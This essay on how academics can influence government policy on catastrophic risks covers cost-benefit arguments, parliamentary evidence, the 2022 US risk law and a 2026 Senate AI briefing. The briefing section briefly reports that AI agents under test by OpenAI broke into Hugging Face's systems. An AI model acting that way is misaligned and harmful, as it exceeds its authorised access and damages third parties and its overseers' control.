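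In practice, the roles of broker and advocate overlap. Oliver and Cairney point out that policymakers often value candid opinions from people they trust more than new research, so an official is likely to listen to the options and then ask which one the academic would choose. The Cambridge centre had not settled the matter when it produced its guide. Rios Rojas and colleagues propose that staff discuss how "providing information" differs from "advocacy", but they also reproduce a summary of the centre's achievements that credits its "research and lobbying activity". A workable compromise is for the academic to act as a broker when estimating the probability of a risk, which her wishes should not influence, and as an open advocate when recommending a remedy. This only works if she tells the official when she switches roles.

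### The words the office uses

An official who agrees with a request still has to defend it to colleagues in terms they accept. The best evidence on this comes from Nathan and Hyams, who held 16 interviews of 30 to 80 minutes from late 2019 into 2020. They spoke to civil servants and to people in companies and campaigning organisations.

They sorted what they heard into four themes. The first was scepticism about existing arrangements. The second, which they call realism, was an awareness of how rivalry between states and short-term incentives limit what anyone can do. Some interviewees blamed the neglect on overwork instead, and one former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The third theme, influence, came from stories of individuals who had changed something by doing their own work well, often by choosing the terms in which others discussed a problem.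 The fourth was governance outside government, with several interviewees placing more hope in codes of conduct, research funders and investors than in ministries.

One interviewee, a UN specialist in health security, said that when a health ministry requests money for "preparedness", the treasury asks what the word means and what return it will get, but budget officials have no standard definition to offer. Another, with long experience at the UN, thought that people can rarely make a difference once political positions have hardened, but that whoever supplies the language early can affect the later argument.

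The interviewees disagreed about whether to use the phrase "global catastrophic risk". One said that it "scares" senior leaders and sounds too far out to the officials who handle risk, and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", which is closer to the terms they already use. Another, who had left government for a non-governmental organisation, wanted to keep the phrase and hoped that in three to five years a four-star general could hear it without thinking of "a doomsday prepper". Both accounts suggest that the phrase put officials off at the time. The second interviewee's hope has partly come true, since Congress wrote the phrase into law in December 2022 and an American academic can now point to the statute, though this doesn't show that generals take the phrase more seriously. Nathan and Hyams suggest that the phrase may get in the way when an academic needs an official to fix a specific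 problem, but may help to make the public aware of these risks as a group.

For the epidemiologist, this means leaving the term "global catastrophic risk" out of her memo to the health department and writing about respirators, staff absence and hospital beds. But the department may then treat her proposal as a matter of hospital supplies and never consider power station workers.

One interviewee's story shows that a successful change can be small. The interviewee, who works to influence legislators, had convinced a high-ranking aide to a member of Congress that one kind of catastrophic risk deserved more attention. The interviewee thought the member neither cared about the subject nor understood it. The interviewee helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive, and a significant amount of money was then to go to research on the ethics of that risk. The story fits the advice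 to find the person who drafts the text. But the account is anonymous and comes from someone who claims part of the credit, and planned spending on ethics research may not reduce the risk.

Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through contacts, which got them some very senior people but probably favoured people already interested in the subject. Not all of the interviewees worked directly on catastrophes, and none was included to represent nuclear policy. The pandemic broke out during the interviews and must have affected some of the answers. The study is good evidence that officials of these kinds exist and hold these views, but an academic can't use it to work out how many of each kind there are or which kind she will meet.

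### Ordinary costs and benefits

Finance ministries assess returns through cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's costs with its expected benefits in monetary terms. American agencies have had to do this for major regulations since the Reagan administration. Shulman and Thornley argue that people who worry about catastrophes should use cost-benefit analysis to make their case to governments, without appealing to the far future.

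Shulman and Thornley are answering Bostrom's argument that extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because of the number of future lives at stake. The argument is common among longtermists, people especially concerned with how humanity's long-term future goes. Shulman and Thornley see two difficulties with putting it to a democratic government. Many voters reject its premise, and anyone who accepts it must also accept extreme policies. A government that took it seriously would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and would soon lose the support of most of its citizens.

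The mask stockpile can serve to compare the two arguments. All of these figures are invented:

- The stockpile costs £600 million, paid now.
- The chance of a severe airborne pandemic in the next ten years is 5 per cent.
- If it comes, the masks prevent 20,000 deaths.
- The Treasury values preventing one death at £2 million.
- Benefits lose 3 per cent of their value for each year of waiting, and the pandemic comes at the end of the ten years.

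The expected number of deaths prevented is 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000, worth £2 billion. Dividing by 1.03<sup>10</sup> (about 1.34) to allow for the wait gives roughly £1.5 billion. This is about two and a half times the cost, so the purchase passes.

Suppose the masks also reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and the Treasury values each of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives at the same £2 million, without discounting. The stockpile is then worth an extra £20,000 trillion. Officials can't use this method, because it would justify spending almost any amount on the masks, and on any other proposal claimed to reduce the risk by one in a million.

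Shulman and Thornley do their own calculation for the United States, looking at events that would kill at least five billion people. They take estimates of the risk over the next century from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these give about 17 per cent for the century and 1.85 per cent for the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

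They then propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. Around 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, so the argument does not depend on benefits to future generations.

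Shulman and Thornley's calculation looks like an ordinary appraisal, but its result depends on a guess that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Officials have methods for setting the value of a life and the discount rate, and Shulman and Thornley choose cautious figures for both, but nobody has measured how much the package would reduce the risk. They support their figure by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing in everything we are unsure of, and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They regard this as a low bar, and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. But a sceptical Treasury official who put the reduction at 0.05 points would get a benefit of $323 billion, which is too small for the package to pass. With their less cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount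 rate, the package breaks even at about 0.025 points. That leaves more room for error, but the official has no better way of checking whether the true reduction is above 0.025 points.

Shulman and Thornley have a good answer for one of the three risks, pandemics, because nobody has to forecast an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad as that have occurred about once a century, which implies a chance of 1 per cent a year. Reducing this chance by a fifth, to 0.8 per cent, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed measures would cost. Someone must still judge whether the measures would achieve this reduction, but health officials are used to making such judgments about vaccines and laboratories. This method does not work for a nuclear war between great powers or a catastrophe caused by AI, since neither has happened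 before. It may also lead a government to prepare only for another COVID-19, for example by settling for surgical masks for hospitals, when a worse pandemic would require more.

Adding up separate appraisals can also break down for global disasters, according to the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work the American Economic Association summarises. They argue that each possible catastrophe is a background risk that affects how much it is worth paying to avert the others, so governments should consider all of them together. These interactions could matter for a $400 billion package, though hardly for one warehouse of masks.

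An official might also suspect that an academic who argues from costs and benefits is privately more concerned with the far future. The suspicion is plausible, since Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, the donor that funds much of this field. He and Thornley reply that longtermists should commit to the cost-benefit standard in politics, in private as well as in public, and make their case for the far future to voters instead. If Americans became willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could properly spend $1.65 billion a year on it, for instance on refuges from which survivors could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist government would, because the best measures pass the cost-benefit test anyway, though this too is a judgment about measures nobody has tried.

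### Saying how much is guesswork

The advice that Oliver and Cairney collected for academics is most contradictory on how to present uncertainty. Some of it is to make simple, definitive statements, and some is to explain the complexity and weaknesses of their research. Following the first may mislead an official, and following the second may leave the official with nothing to put in a memo.

Rios Rojas and colleagues warn more specifically that if the numbers are estimates, the academic should say so clearly, so that officials do not mistake them for the product of quantitative analysis. The academic should also check that officials have understood the numbers, to avoid a backlash. The temptation to offer a frightening percentage is strong, because it satisfies two items on Rios Rojas and colleagues' own checklist. They ask researchers whether their work includes estimated probabilities,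 because quantitative data are often well received, and whether it will stir the reader's emotions.

Percentages are a particular problem because a guess and a measurement look the same on the page. Ord's 3 per cent for engineered pandemics is one careful person's judgment, whereas a 3 per cent infection rate from a survey of 50,000 people is a measurement with a known margin of error. Arithmetic makes the confusion worse because it can give a guess decimal places. Shulman and Thornley calculate their 1.85 per cent for the coming decade from three judgments, any of which could be several times too high or too low. They say openly that such estimates involve difficult judgment calls, but that caveat can easily get lost when an assistant copies the number into a briefing.

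The epidemiologist can partly avoid this problem by working out which number the decision depends on. With the invented figures above, the stockpile pays for itself if the chance of a severe pandemic within ten years is more than about 1 in 50. She can write, in three lines, that the purchase is worth making above that chance, that she thinks the chance is about 1 in 20, and that colleagues she asked gave answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. The request stays simple, the official can see that the 1 in 20 is an opinion, and the Treasury knows what it would have to believe to refuse.

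If an academic advising an official to stockpile masks reports that at least one of her colleagues puts the risk at 1 in 100, the official may decide against the stockpile, because that estimate is below the threshold for action. If she leaves the estimate out and the official hears of it from somebody else, she will probably lose the argument about the masks and the next one as well.

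## Giving evidence to legislatures

An academic with a finished proposal can put it before Parliament without knowing a minister or an official. Committees of both Houses run inquiries and ask anyone with relevant knowledge to send written evidence, which takes a few days to prepare. The other ways of giving evidence require an invitation. They also differ in what stays on the public record and whether the government must respond.

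| | Who starts it | What stays on record | Penalty for misleading members | Government reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written evidence, Britain | Anyone can answer a public call | The text, usually published under the author's name | Contempt of Parliament | To the committee's report, not to the submission |
| Oral evidence, Britain | The committee invites | Video and transcript | Contempt of Parliament (oaths are rare) | To the committee's report |
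| Hearing, United States | The chair invites most witnesses, the minority party some | Written statement, video and transcript | Possible prosecution, for perjury if the witness took an oath | None due |
| Private briefing | Any member can convene one | Usually nothing public | Mostly loss of reputation | None due |

The epidemiologist who wants a mask stockpile would probably start with written evidence. A committee publishes its questions with a deadline, and she answers the ones she knows about. Committees want unpublished material, so she can't simply send in her paper on airborne viruses. If her evidence says that a manufacturer's masks leak, the manufacturer can't sue her for libel over that statement once the committee has published it. The committee's staff also look through the submissions for people worth questioning in person, so a clear submission can lead to an invitation to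 testify.

Rios Rojas and colleagues describe how the Cambridge centre responded to an open call from the House of Lords for evidence on AI. The team drafted in a shared online document, set out the evidence in bullet points with a diagram of how the topics connected, and kept the final paper short. They gave each follow-up question to the member with the right expertise, and the co-authors approved the answer before it was sent. Getting this approval is slow, but it stops one author from committing the others to a number they don't believe.

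Witnesses who appear in person before a British committee usually sit in a small panel and answer questions for about an hour. In Congress, a witness sends a written statement in advance, summarises it in about five minutes, and then takes questions from the two parties in turn. Members often get only five minutes each, and some use most of it to make a speech. The House of Representatives also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and money from foreign governments, so a university researcher may have a long form to fill in. Investigating committees may put witnesses under oath, which poses little risk to an honest academic but is a good reason for her to be clear about which of her numbers are guesses.

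The British government normally responds to a select committee's report within two months. It has to address the recommendations but need not agree with them, and it can welcome a recommendation without acting on it. An American administration has no general duty to respond to a hearing. But members of a congressional committee can draft a law and try to pass it, while a British select committee can only recommend that the government do so.

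### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

In 2020, during the first year of COVID-19, the House of Lords set up a committee to examine how Britain assesses and plans for risks. Lord Arbuthnot, a former Conservative defence minister, chaired it. The committee's first question to witnesses was what they understood by "extreme risk", a term that some researchers had spent years defining. Five of these researchers, including Avin and Sundaram, replied for the Cambridge centre. Their *Written evidence (RSK0063)* addressed six of the committee's questions and added a section on international governance that the committee had not asked for.

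Avin and colleagues proposed breaking every extreme risk into three parts: a system that people need to survive, a way for damage to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. A disease, for example, becomes a global catastrophe if it kills a large share of those it infects, travels through transport networks, and escapes control because nobody identified it quickly enough. Looking at risks this way shows that very different hazards can do harm through the same weak points, so the researchers wanted the government to strengthen systems such as power, food and public information, as well as preparing for each hazard on its list.

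The submission is scholarly and clearly organised, but it would have been hard for an official to act on. It makes more than a dozen recommendations and doesn't estimate the cost of any of them. The researchers also recommend that the committee "expand capacity" for spotting future threats. Only the government could do that, so they presumably meant that the committee should recommend it. The committee had asked broad questions, though, and a submission that only asked for masks would have left most of them unanswered.

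Martin Rees, who co-founded the Cambridge centre, sat on the committee. This was proper, since the Lords appoint members partly for their expertise and members declare their interests. But it makes the inquiry a poor test of what a written submission can achieve by itself. If the committee took up one of the centre's ideas, Rees could have explained it to the other members in person, and he might well have raised it even if the centre had submitted nothing.

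The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. It criticised the government for assessing risks too secretively and for paying too little attention to how one emergency can set off another. It called for a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Ministers replied in March 2022 but left much of their response to a resilience strategy that officials were still writing. The government published that strategy in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework.

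The centre got something close to what it had asked for on some of its proposals. Avin and colleagues had called for regular, transparent and formal horizon scanning (an organised search for emerging threats) that cut across different kinds of risk, and the committee also pressed for openness. In August 2023 the government published a National Risk Register that drew directly on its classified assessment and gave much more detail than earlier editions. In 2025 it added a public analysis of slower, long-term risks. However, the Cabinet Office had already asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how it assessed risks, and it might have made similar changes without the Lords.

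The argument for strengthening shared systems was also well received. The committee agreed that preparation should not depend on guessing the right hazard, and the Resilience Framework emphasised capabilities that help in many kinds of emergency. But Britain had just suffered enormous harm from COVID-19, a coronavirus disease, after preparing mainly for influenza. Officials very likely saw the problem without the submission from Cambridge, though it may have helped them describe it.

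Avin and colleagues also wanted Britain to take an early lead on treaties to limit or prohibit military uses of AI, especially near nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States stated that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This commitment was much narrower than the proposed treaties, and diplomats who work on nuclear weapons had their own reasons for making it. There is little reason to attribute it to one paragraph of evidence to an inquiry about domestic planning.

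The idea of a chief risk officer had other academic backing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank, had called for one in *Future Proof* six months before the committee did. The government instead created a head of resilience, a civil servant with a narrower job. Supporters could reasonably call this a partial victory, because the government put a senior person in charge of resilience but did not give that person the authority to challenge departments about neglected risks.

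The Lords had appointed the committee for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist when it reported, a year before the Resilience Framework came out. A permanent committee can call a minister back after two years and ask what has happened. After a special inquiry, that work falls to the Lords Liaison Committee, which also has to follow up special inquiries on every other subject. An academic who gives evidence to a temporary committee should probably expect to do some of the follow-up herself, for instance by getting a sympathetic peer to table a question.

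### A parliamentary group and a bill

Academics can help to set up an all-party parliamentary group instead of waiting for a committee to ask the right question. These groups are informal associations of MPs and peers interested in a subject. They can hold meetings in Parliament, publish reports and introduce researchers to politicians, and their members can table questions and amendments as individuals. They can't compel a minister to attend, and the government doesn't have to answer their reports. Groups often call their work an "inquiry", so outsiders can easily confuse it with the work of a select committee.

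The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations came out of a paper in the journal *Futures*. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and two co-authors considered how British policymakers could represent people not yet born, and recommended such a group. The fullest account of what followed is *Existential Risk*, a REF impact case study by the University of Cambridge. (British universities use these case studies to claim effects of their research outside academia, and the results influence their funding.) According to the case study, the Cambridge centre's researchers created the group with MPs and peers from several parties and provided its secretariat for the first year. Four of the researchers spoke at the group's five events on technological risks, and one, Simon Beard, wrote the report on the events.

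The centre recommended the group, helped to found it, ran its office, supplied speakers and wrote up the results. The group's coordinator testified that it would not exist without the centre's research, and there is little reason to doubt this. This is an unusually clear case of counterfactual influence, but the group had no power, and the centre itself made most of the decisions involved. It is harder to tell whether anyone who did have power acted differently because of the group. The University of Cambridge mentions advice to civil servants at the department for digital policy and references in parliamentary debates, but not a decision that the group changed.

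The strongest candidate for academic influence is the Future Generations Bill. John Bird, a member of the Lords who co-founded the street newspaper *The Big Issue*, became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited the Cambridge centre on 1 March to discuss a campaign. Researchers there advised on the drafting of the bill, which included some recommendations from the *Futures* paper. Bird later confirmed that his campaign would not have started without the centre's work. He was in a position to know, though he was also doing a favour for people who had helped him. He also had another model, because Wales had passed a law in 2015 requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and had appointed a commissioner for future generations.

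Rios Rojas and colleagues explain how an academic can get a bill presented to Parliament. She writes a briefing paper, keeps a database of parliamentarians and their interests, finds allies at events and recruits people who know how to campaign and raise money. Parliamentary staff help with templates and drafting. Most of the difficulty starts once the bill is presented, because bills from individual members compete for very little time, and those the government does not support usually fail. Bird introduced versions of his bill in the Lords, but none became law. The 2021–22 version lapsed when the session ended.

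The project produced a new bill, which the Cambridge guide lists as a possible sign of policy impact. It also led Parliament to debate the interests of future generations, which it rarely does. But the bill would have placed new duties on public bodies across the country, and no minister wanted those duties enough to find parliamentary time for the bill. A narrower proposal, asking one department to publish one long-term assessment, might have passed.

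Parliamentary groups are also fragile. Every group ends when Parliament dissolves for an election, as it did in May 2024, and has to find willing members and register again afterwards. Many MPs who had spent years learning about a subject lost their seats that summer. Parliament also tightened the rules in 2024, partly because of concern that lobbyists were running groups for their own purposes. The Cambridge guide advised researchers to get ten MPs to sign up, but a group now needs at least 20 members and must have officers from both the governing party and the official opposition.

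### The American law of 2022

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had stronger sponsors than Lord Bird's bill. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rob Portman of Ohio was its senior Republican. They introduced the bill in June 2022. Congress then added a revised version to the defence authorisation act, a very large bill that it passes every year, so the measure did not need a separate vote. Lord Bird had no minister's support, and no must-pass bill to which he could add his proposals.

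Academics supplied the law's vocabulary. Philosophers and risk researchers used "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" as technical terms well before Congress did, and the senators' staff probably got them from that work. It is much harder to credit a particular academic with the law itself. Portman and Peters had just spent two years dealing with a pandemic on the committee that oversees emergency management, and might have wanted some assessment of extreme risks whatever academics wrote. Perhaps the senators' own experience and position explain why there was an assessment, and academics influenced what it was about.

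The Department of Homeland Security gave the assessment to a research centre that the non-profit research organisation RAND runs on its behalf. RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* at the end of October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. The team concluded that the last four, which human activity strongly affects, could become more dangerous over the next decade. The writers were RAND staff, so university researchers influenced the assessment mainly through the publications that RAND drew on, though the team would have had far less to work with without the previous fifteen years of papers on catastrophic risk.

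The assessment came out days before a presidential election, and a new administration inherited it. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and Peters is not standing for re-election in November 2026, so both sponsors will have left the Senate long before the next assessment is due. The law requires officials to assess the risks and to plan for looking after civilians in a catastrophe, but it doesn't require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. An academic who wanted the government to buy respirators could cite the assessment but would still have to find the funding.

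### Hinton's briefing in September 2026

Academics have also tried to warn Congress about AI in person. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, held a livestreamed panel at the Capitol. The speakers were the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, who both joined by video from China (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026). Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. Krueger thought three years of warnings had produced little response from governments.

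Washington became much more interested in AI risk in September, but not mainly because of academics. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another technology company. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, calling it "the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher". This can't be literally true, given the April panel and the many hearings before it, but it suggests that politicians remembered little of the earlier testimony.

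Sanders wrote to his fellow senators on 9 September to invite them to a private briefing, which he scheduled for an hour on the afternoon of 16 September (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The three speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics; Tegmark, who came both as an academic and as co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Cotra could therefore describe evidence that the senators had not read in the newspapers.

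Because it was a briefing and not a hearing, nobody took an oath and there is no public transcript. Accounts of what Hinton told the members come from his and others' comments to journalists, and from press articles that mostly repeat an NBC News report of 17 September. They differ on some details. Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* reports that he warned the lawmakers that people had "maybe a year", and little longer, to get AI under control. Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*, writes that he said this to reporters. The difference matters little for the substance, but without a transcript nobody can check exactly what the senators heard.

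Hinton's request was broad. He told reporters that AI had begun to design better AI, that this would get out of control unless somebody acted, and that "We need to slow down" (NDTV Profit, 2026). An automatic summary at the top of Fourlis's article also credits Hinton with proposing a law to build off switches into advanced models, but this looks like a confusion with a senator's bill. Tegmark was more specific. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that he wanted an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them in the United States. A senator who agreed with both men would still have had to work out what to put in a bill.

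According to Fourlis, John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator in the room. He didn't need much persuading, because he already had a bill that would make developers of advanced AI install a "kill switch". On the same day he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement might cover even the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, saying that another study could mean more delay.

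Academics might have benefited from Paul's committee. It could have taken public evidence for months and asked them what a kill switch should cover, a real technical question that the bill's opponents deserved to have answered. But Kennedy also had a point, because earlier AI working groups and committees in Congress had produced only basic proposals and road maps, according to the Hindustan Times.

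Sanders said after the briefing that he sensed growing urgency among members, according to Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*. The briefing's effect on legislation is harder to measure, because most of the proposals predated it. On 23 September, a week after Hinton spoke, Sanders and his allies unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the ban on 3 September, before Sanders sent out his invitation. Two members of the House, one from each party, had introduced another kill-switch bill in July.

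By early October Congress had passed none of these bills. It had little chance to, because the House had left in mid-September to campaign and would not return until after the November elections. Hinton had estimated that members had about a year, and the break took up the first two months.

The briefing had less influence on the proposal with the best prospects. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on a bill with the Republicans Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, and John Thune, the majority leader. It would require developers to test their models with government experts, focusing on nuclear and biological threats. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported that sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Like the 2022 law, it had senior sponsors in both parties, and its requirement was fairly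 modest. It would not slow AI development in the way Hinton wanted, except perhaps by the time the tests take.

Having Sanders as host probably limited what the briefing could achieve. He invited senators of both parties, but he was also the Senate's best-known supporter of a pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A Republican who was worried about AI but opposed a ban could reasonably have expected the briefing to argue for one, and stayed away. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* describes an existing party divide. The Democratic leaders in both chambers called for urgent action, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China. An academic can't do much about such a divide, but Hinton could have asked for a Republican co-host, and it might have been worth delaying the briefing by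 a week to get one.

He may have another chance to testify, this time on the record. House Democrats were considering creating a select committee on AI if they won the House in November. Unlike Sanders's briefing, it could hold public hearings and compel companies to hand over documents. But a House select committee expires at the end of each two-year Congress unless the next House votes to renew it.

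## Advisory posts and jobs inside government

An academic with a post inside government can read a policy while officials are still drafting it, and sometimes change it with a comment in the margin, whereas a witness before a parliamentary or congressional committee usually comments after officials have drafted it. In return, the academic accepts limits on what she can say in public, which generally tighten as her access improves. The main kinds of post compare roughly as follows, though details vary between departments and between Britain and the United States.

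| Post | Who appoints | What the holder sees | What the holder may say in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientific adviser (Britain) | Senior officials, with the Prime Minister's approval for the government's own adviser | Most relevant papers, including secret ones | Can explain the science, but not attack the policy |
| Standing committee | A minister, an agency head or the President | What the department chooses to share | Own views, if she doesn't present them as the committee's |
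| Emergency committee | The chief scientific adviser decides who attends | New data, but rarely the ministers' own discussion | Own views, but not confidential papers |
| Commissioned review | Whoever wants the review | What the department provides | The findings, usually in a published report |
| Secondment or fellowship | The host office, by agreement with an employer or funder | What the job requires | Very little about the work |
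| Full appointment | A minister, the President or senior officials | What the job requires, sometimes including intelligence | The government's position |

Suppose the epidemiologist who wants a mask stockpile becomes a department's chief scientific adviser. She sees the specification before ministers do and can object to it in private. If they buy surgical masks anyway, she may have to join them at a press conference and answer truthfully about how well the masks work without calling the purchase a mistake. On a standing committee, she could put her preference for respirators in the published minutes, but the department would probably set the committee's questions and might never ask about masks. Leaders of the US Department of the Air Force likewise identify the topics that its board of outside scientists studies, Smith (2026) reports in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members*.

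Members of a standing committee can still be blunt. In WYSO's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), the mathematician Juan Meza recalls a committee that advised the Department of Energy against investing in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly agreed. Meza thinks the members could say no because they were supposed to be independent.

Emergency committees can bring academics closer to a decision, but only while the emergency lasts. In Britain, the Government Office for Science runs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises COBR, the meetings at which ministers and officials coordinate their response. Parrish (2019), in *Extreme Risks*, describes how the environment department drew up recovery plans on SAGE's advice after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, where the number of contaminated sites grew to twelve. However, the agent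 was so unusual and the politics so delicate that officials could not consult their normal outside contacts on decontamination, and the military did the work. Academics without security clearance can therefore be excluded from the response to a disaster they have studied.

In Britain's best-known dispute over what advisers may say, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drug misuse in 2009, after Nutt publicly argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Johnson said Nutt could not both advise the government and campaign against its policy. The next year the government published principles that protect advisers' right to speak and publish. They also ask the government and its advisers not to undermine mutual trust, which leaves ministers plenty of room to decide that an adviser has gone too far.

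### The 2014 chapter on existential risk

A chief scientific adviser can also publish outsiders' ideas in government reports. Mark Walport, then the British government's adviser, devoted his annual report for 2014 to innovation and risk, and his office collected chapters from outside experts as evidence. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, both at Oxford, wrote one on existential risk. Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the new Cambridge centre, contributed a page on deliberately altering the climate, warning that one country or even one wealthy person could attempt it.

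Beckstead and Ord (2014) begin *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* with the risk from nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of killing everybody in any one century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)<sup>2,000</sup>, which is less than 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. They repeat the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that survived for about 18,000 centuries, with a risk of 1 in 5,000. They put this result below 2 per cent as well, but it is nearly 3, which does not change the conclusion. There is no similarly reassuring record for technology. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

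Beckstead and Ord made more cautious claims about AI. They cite a survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field, in which the median respondent gave an 8 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity. But only 29 replied, and Beckstead and Ord point out that building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. They also describe a 2009 panel of leading AI researchers who doubted that such systems would escape control. They conclude that nobody could rule the risk out, and that the government should include it in its horizon scanning. This is close to what an honest broker would do. The request was also cheap enough for an official to grant without asking the Treasury.

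The chapter appeared in the volume of evidence that accompanied Walport's own report, and a notice at the front states that the contributors' views are not government policy. No minister had to reply to the chapter, but it gave researchers an official publication to cite, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh later cited it.

Finding an official who acted on the chapter is much harder. In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI that, by Politico's count, dealt with existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability". The National Risk Register mentioned AI as a long-term risk that August, but by then ChatGPT had been public for eight months and the Prime Minister was planning a summit on AI safety. The chapter may have helped officials who were already worried, since a chief scientific adviser's report is safer to cite than a philosopher, but nobody seems to have documented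 a case of this.

### SAGE and the Imperial College report

The evidence on COVID-19 is far better, because a public inquiry has obtained the emails and questioned the people who wrote them. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, attached 384 exhibits to his evidence, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2023). He attended SAGE and belonged to the modelling committee that supplied it with forecasts. He and John Edmunds had helped found the committee about 15 years earlier to prepare for pandemic influenza. On 2 March 2020 it warned in a report of more than 500,000 deaths, according to *Johnson listened to his scientists*, a Reuters investigation published by Eastern Eye.

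Imperial College London's *Timing and triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), a paper on when to introduce restrictions, followed four days later. On 10 March Ferguson emailed it to Ben Warner, an adviser in Downing Street, because he wanted the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, to see it. Ferguson took part in SAGE, the government's main emergency committee, but he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he would not have sent the email if he had been satisfied that SAGE was conveying his views properly. His position presumably made this private route easier to use, since an unknown academic's email could have gone to a general inbox.

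On 16 March 2020 the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team published its best-known paper, *Report 9*. The modellers had adapted a simulation of influenza in which virtual people meet at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that about 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. They predicted that about 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus if nobody changed their behaviour. For Great Britain's roughly 65 million people, that implies about 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009 deaths, or a little under half a million. The full simulation gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

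The modellers then compared two policies. Under mitigation, the government would isolate the sick and protect older people to slow the epidemic. About 250,000 people in Britain would still die, and patients would need roughly eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Under suppression, everybody would have to reduce their contacts. Far fewer people would die, but the government would have to keep the restrictions, or turn them on and off, until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later.

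The same day, Johnson asked people to avoid pubs and unnecessary contact. The government announced school closures on 18 March, ordered pubs to shut on 20 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Many newspapers concluded that the Imperial report had changed the policy.

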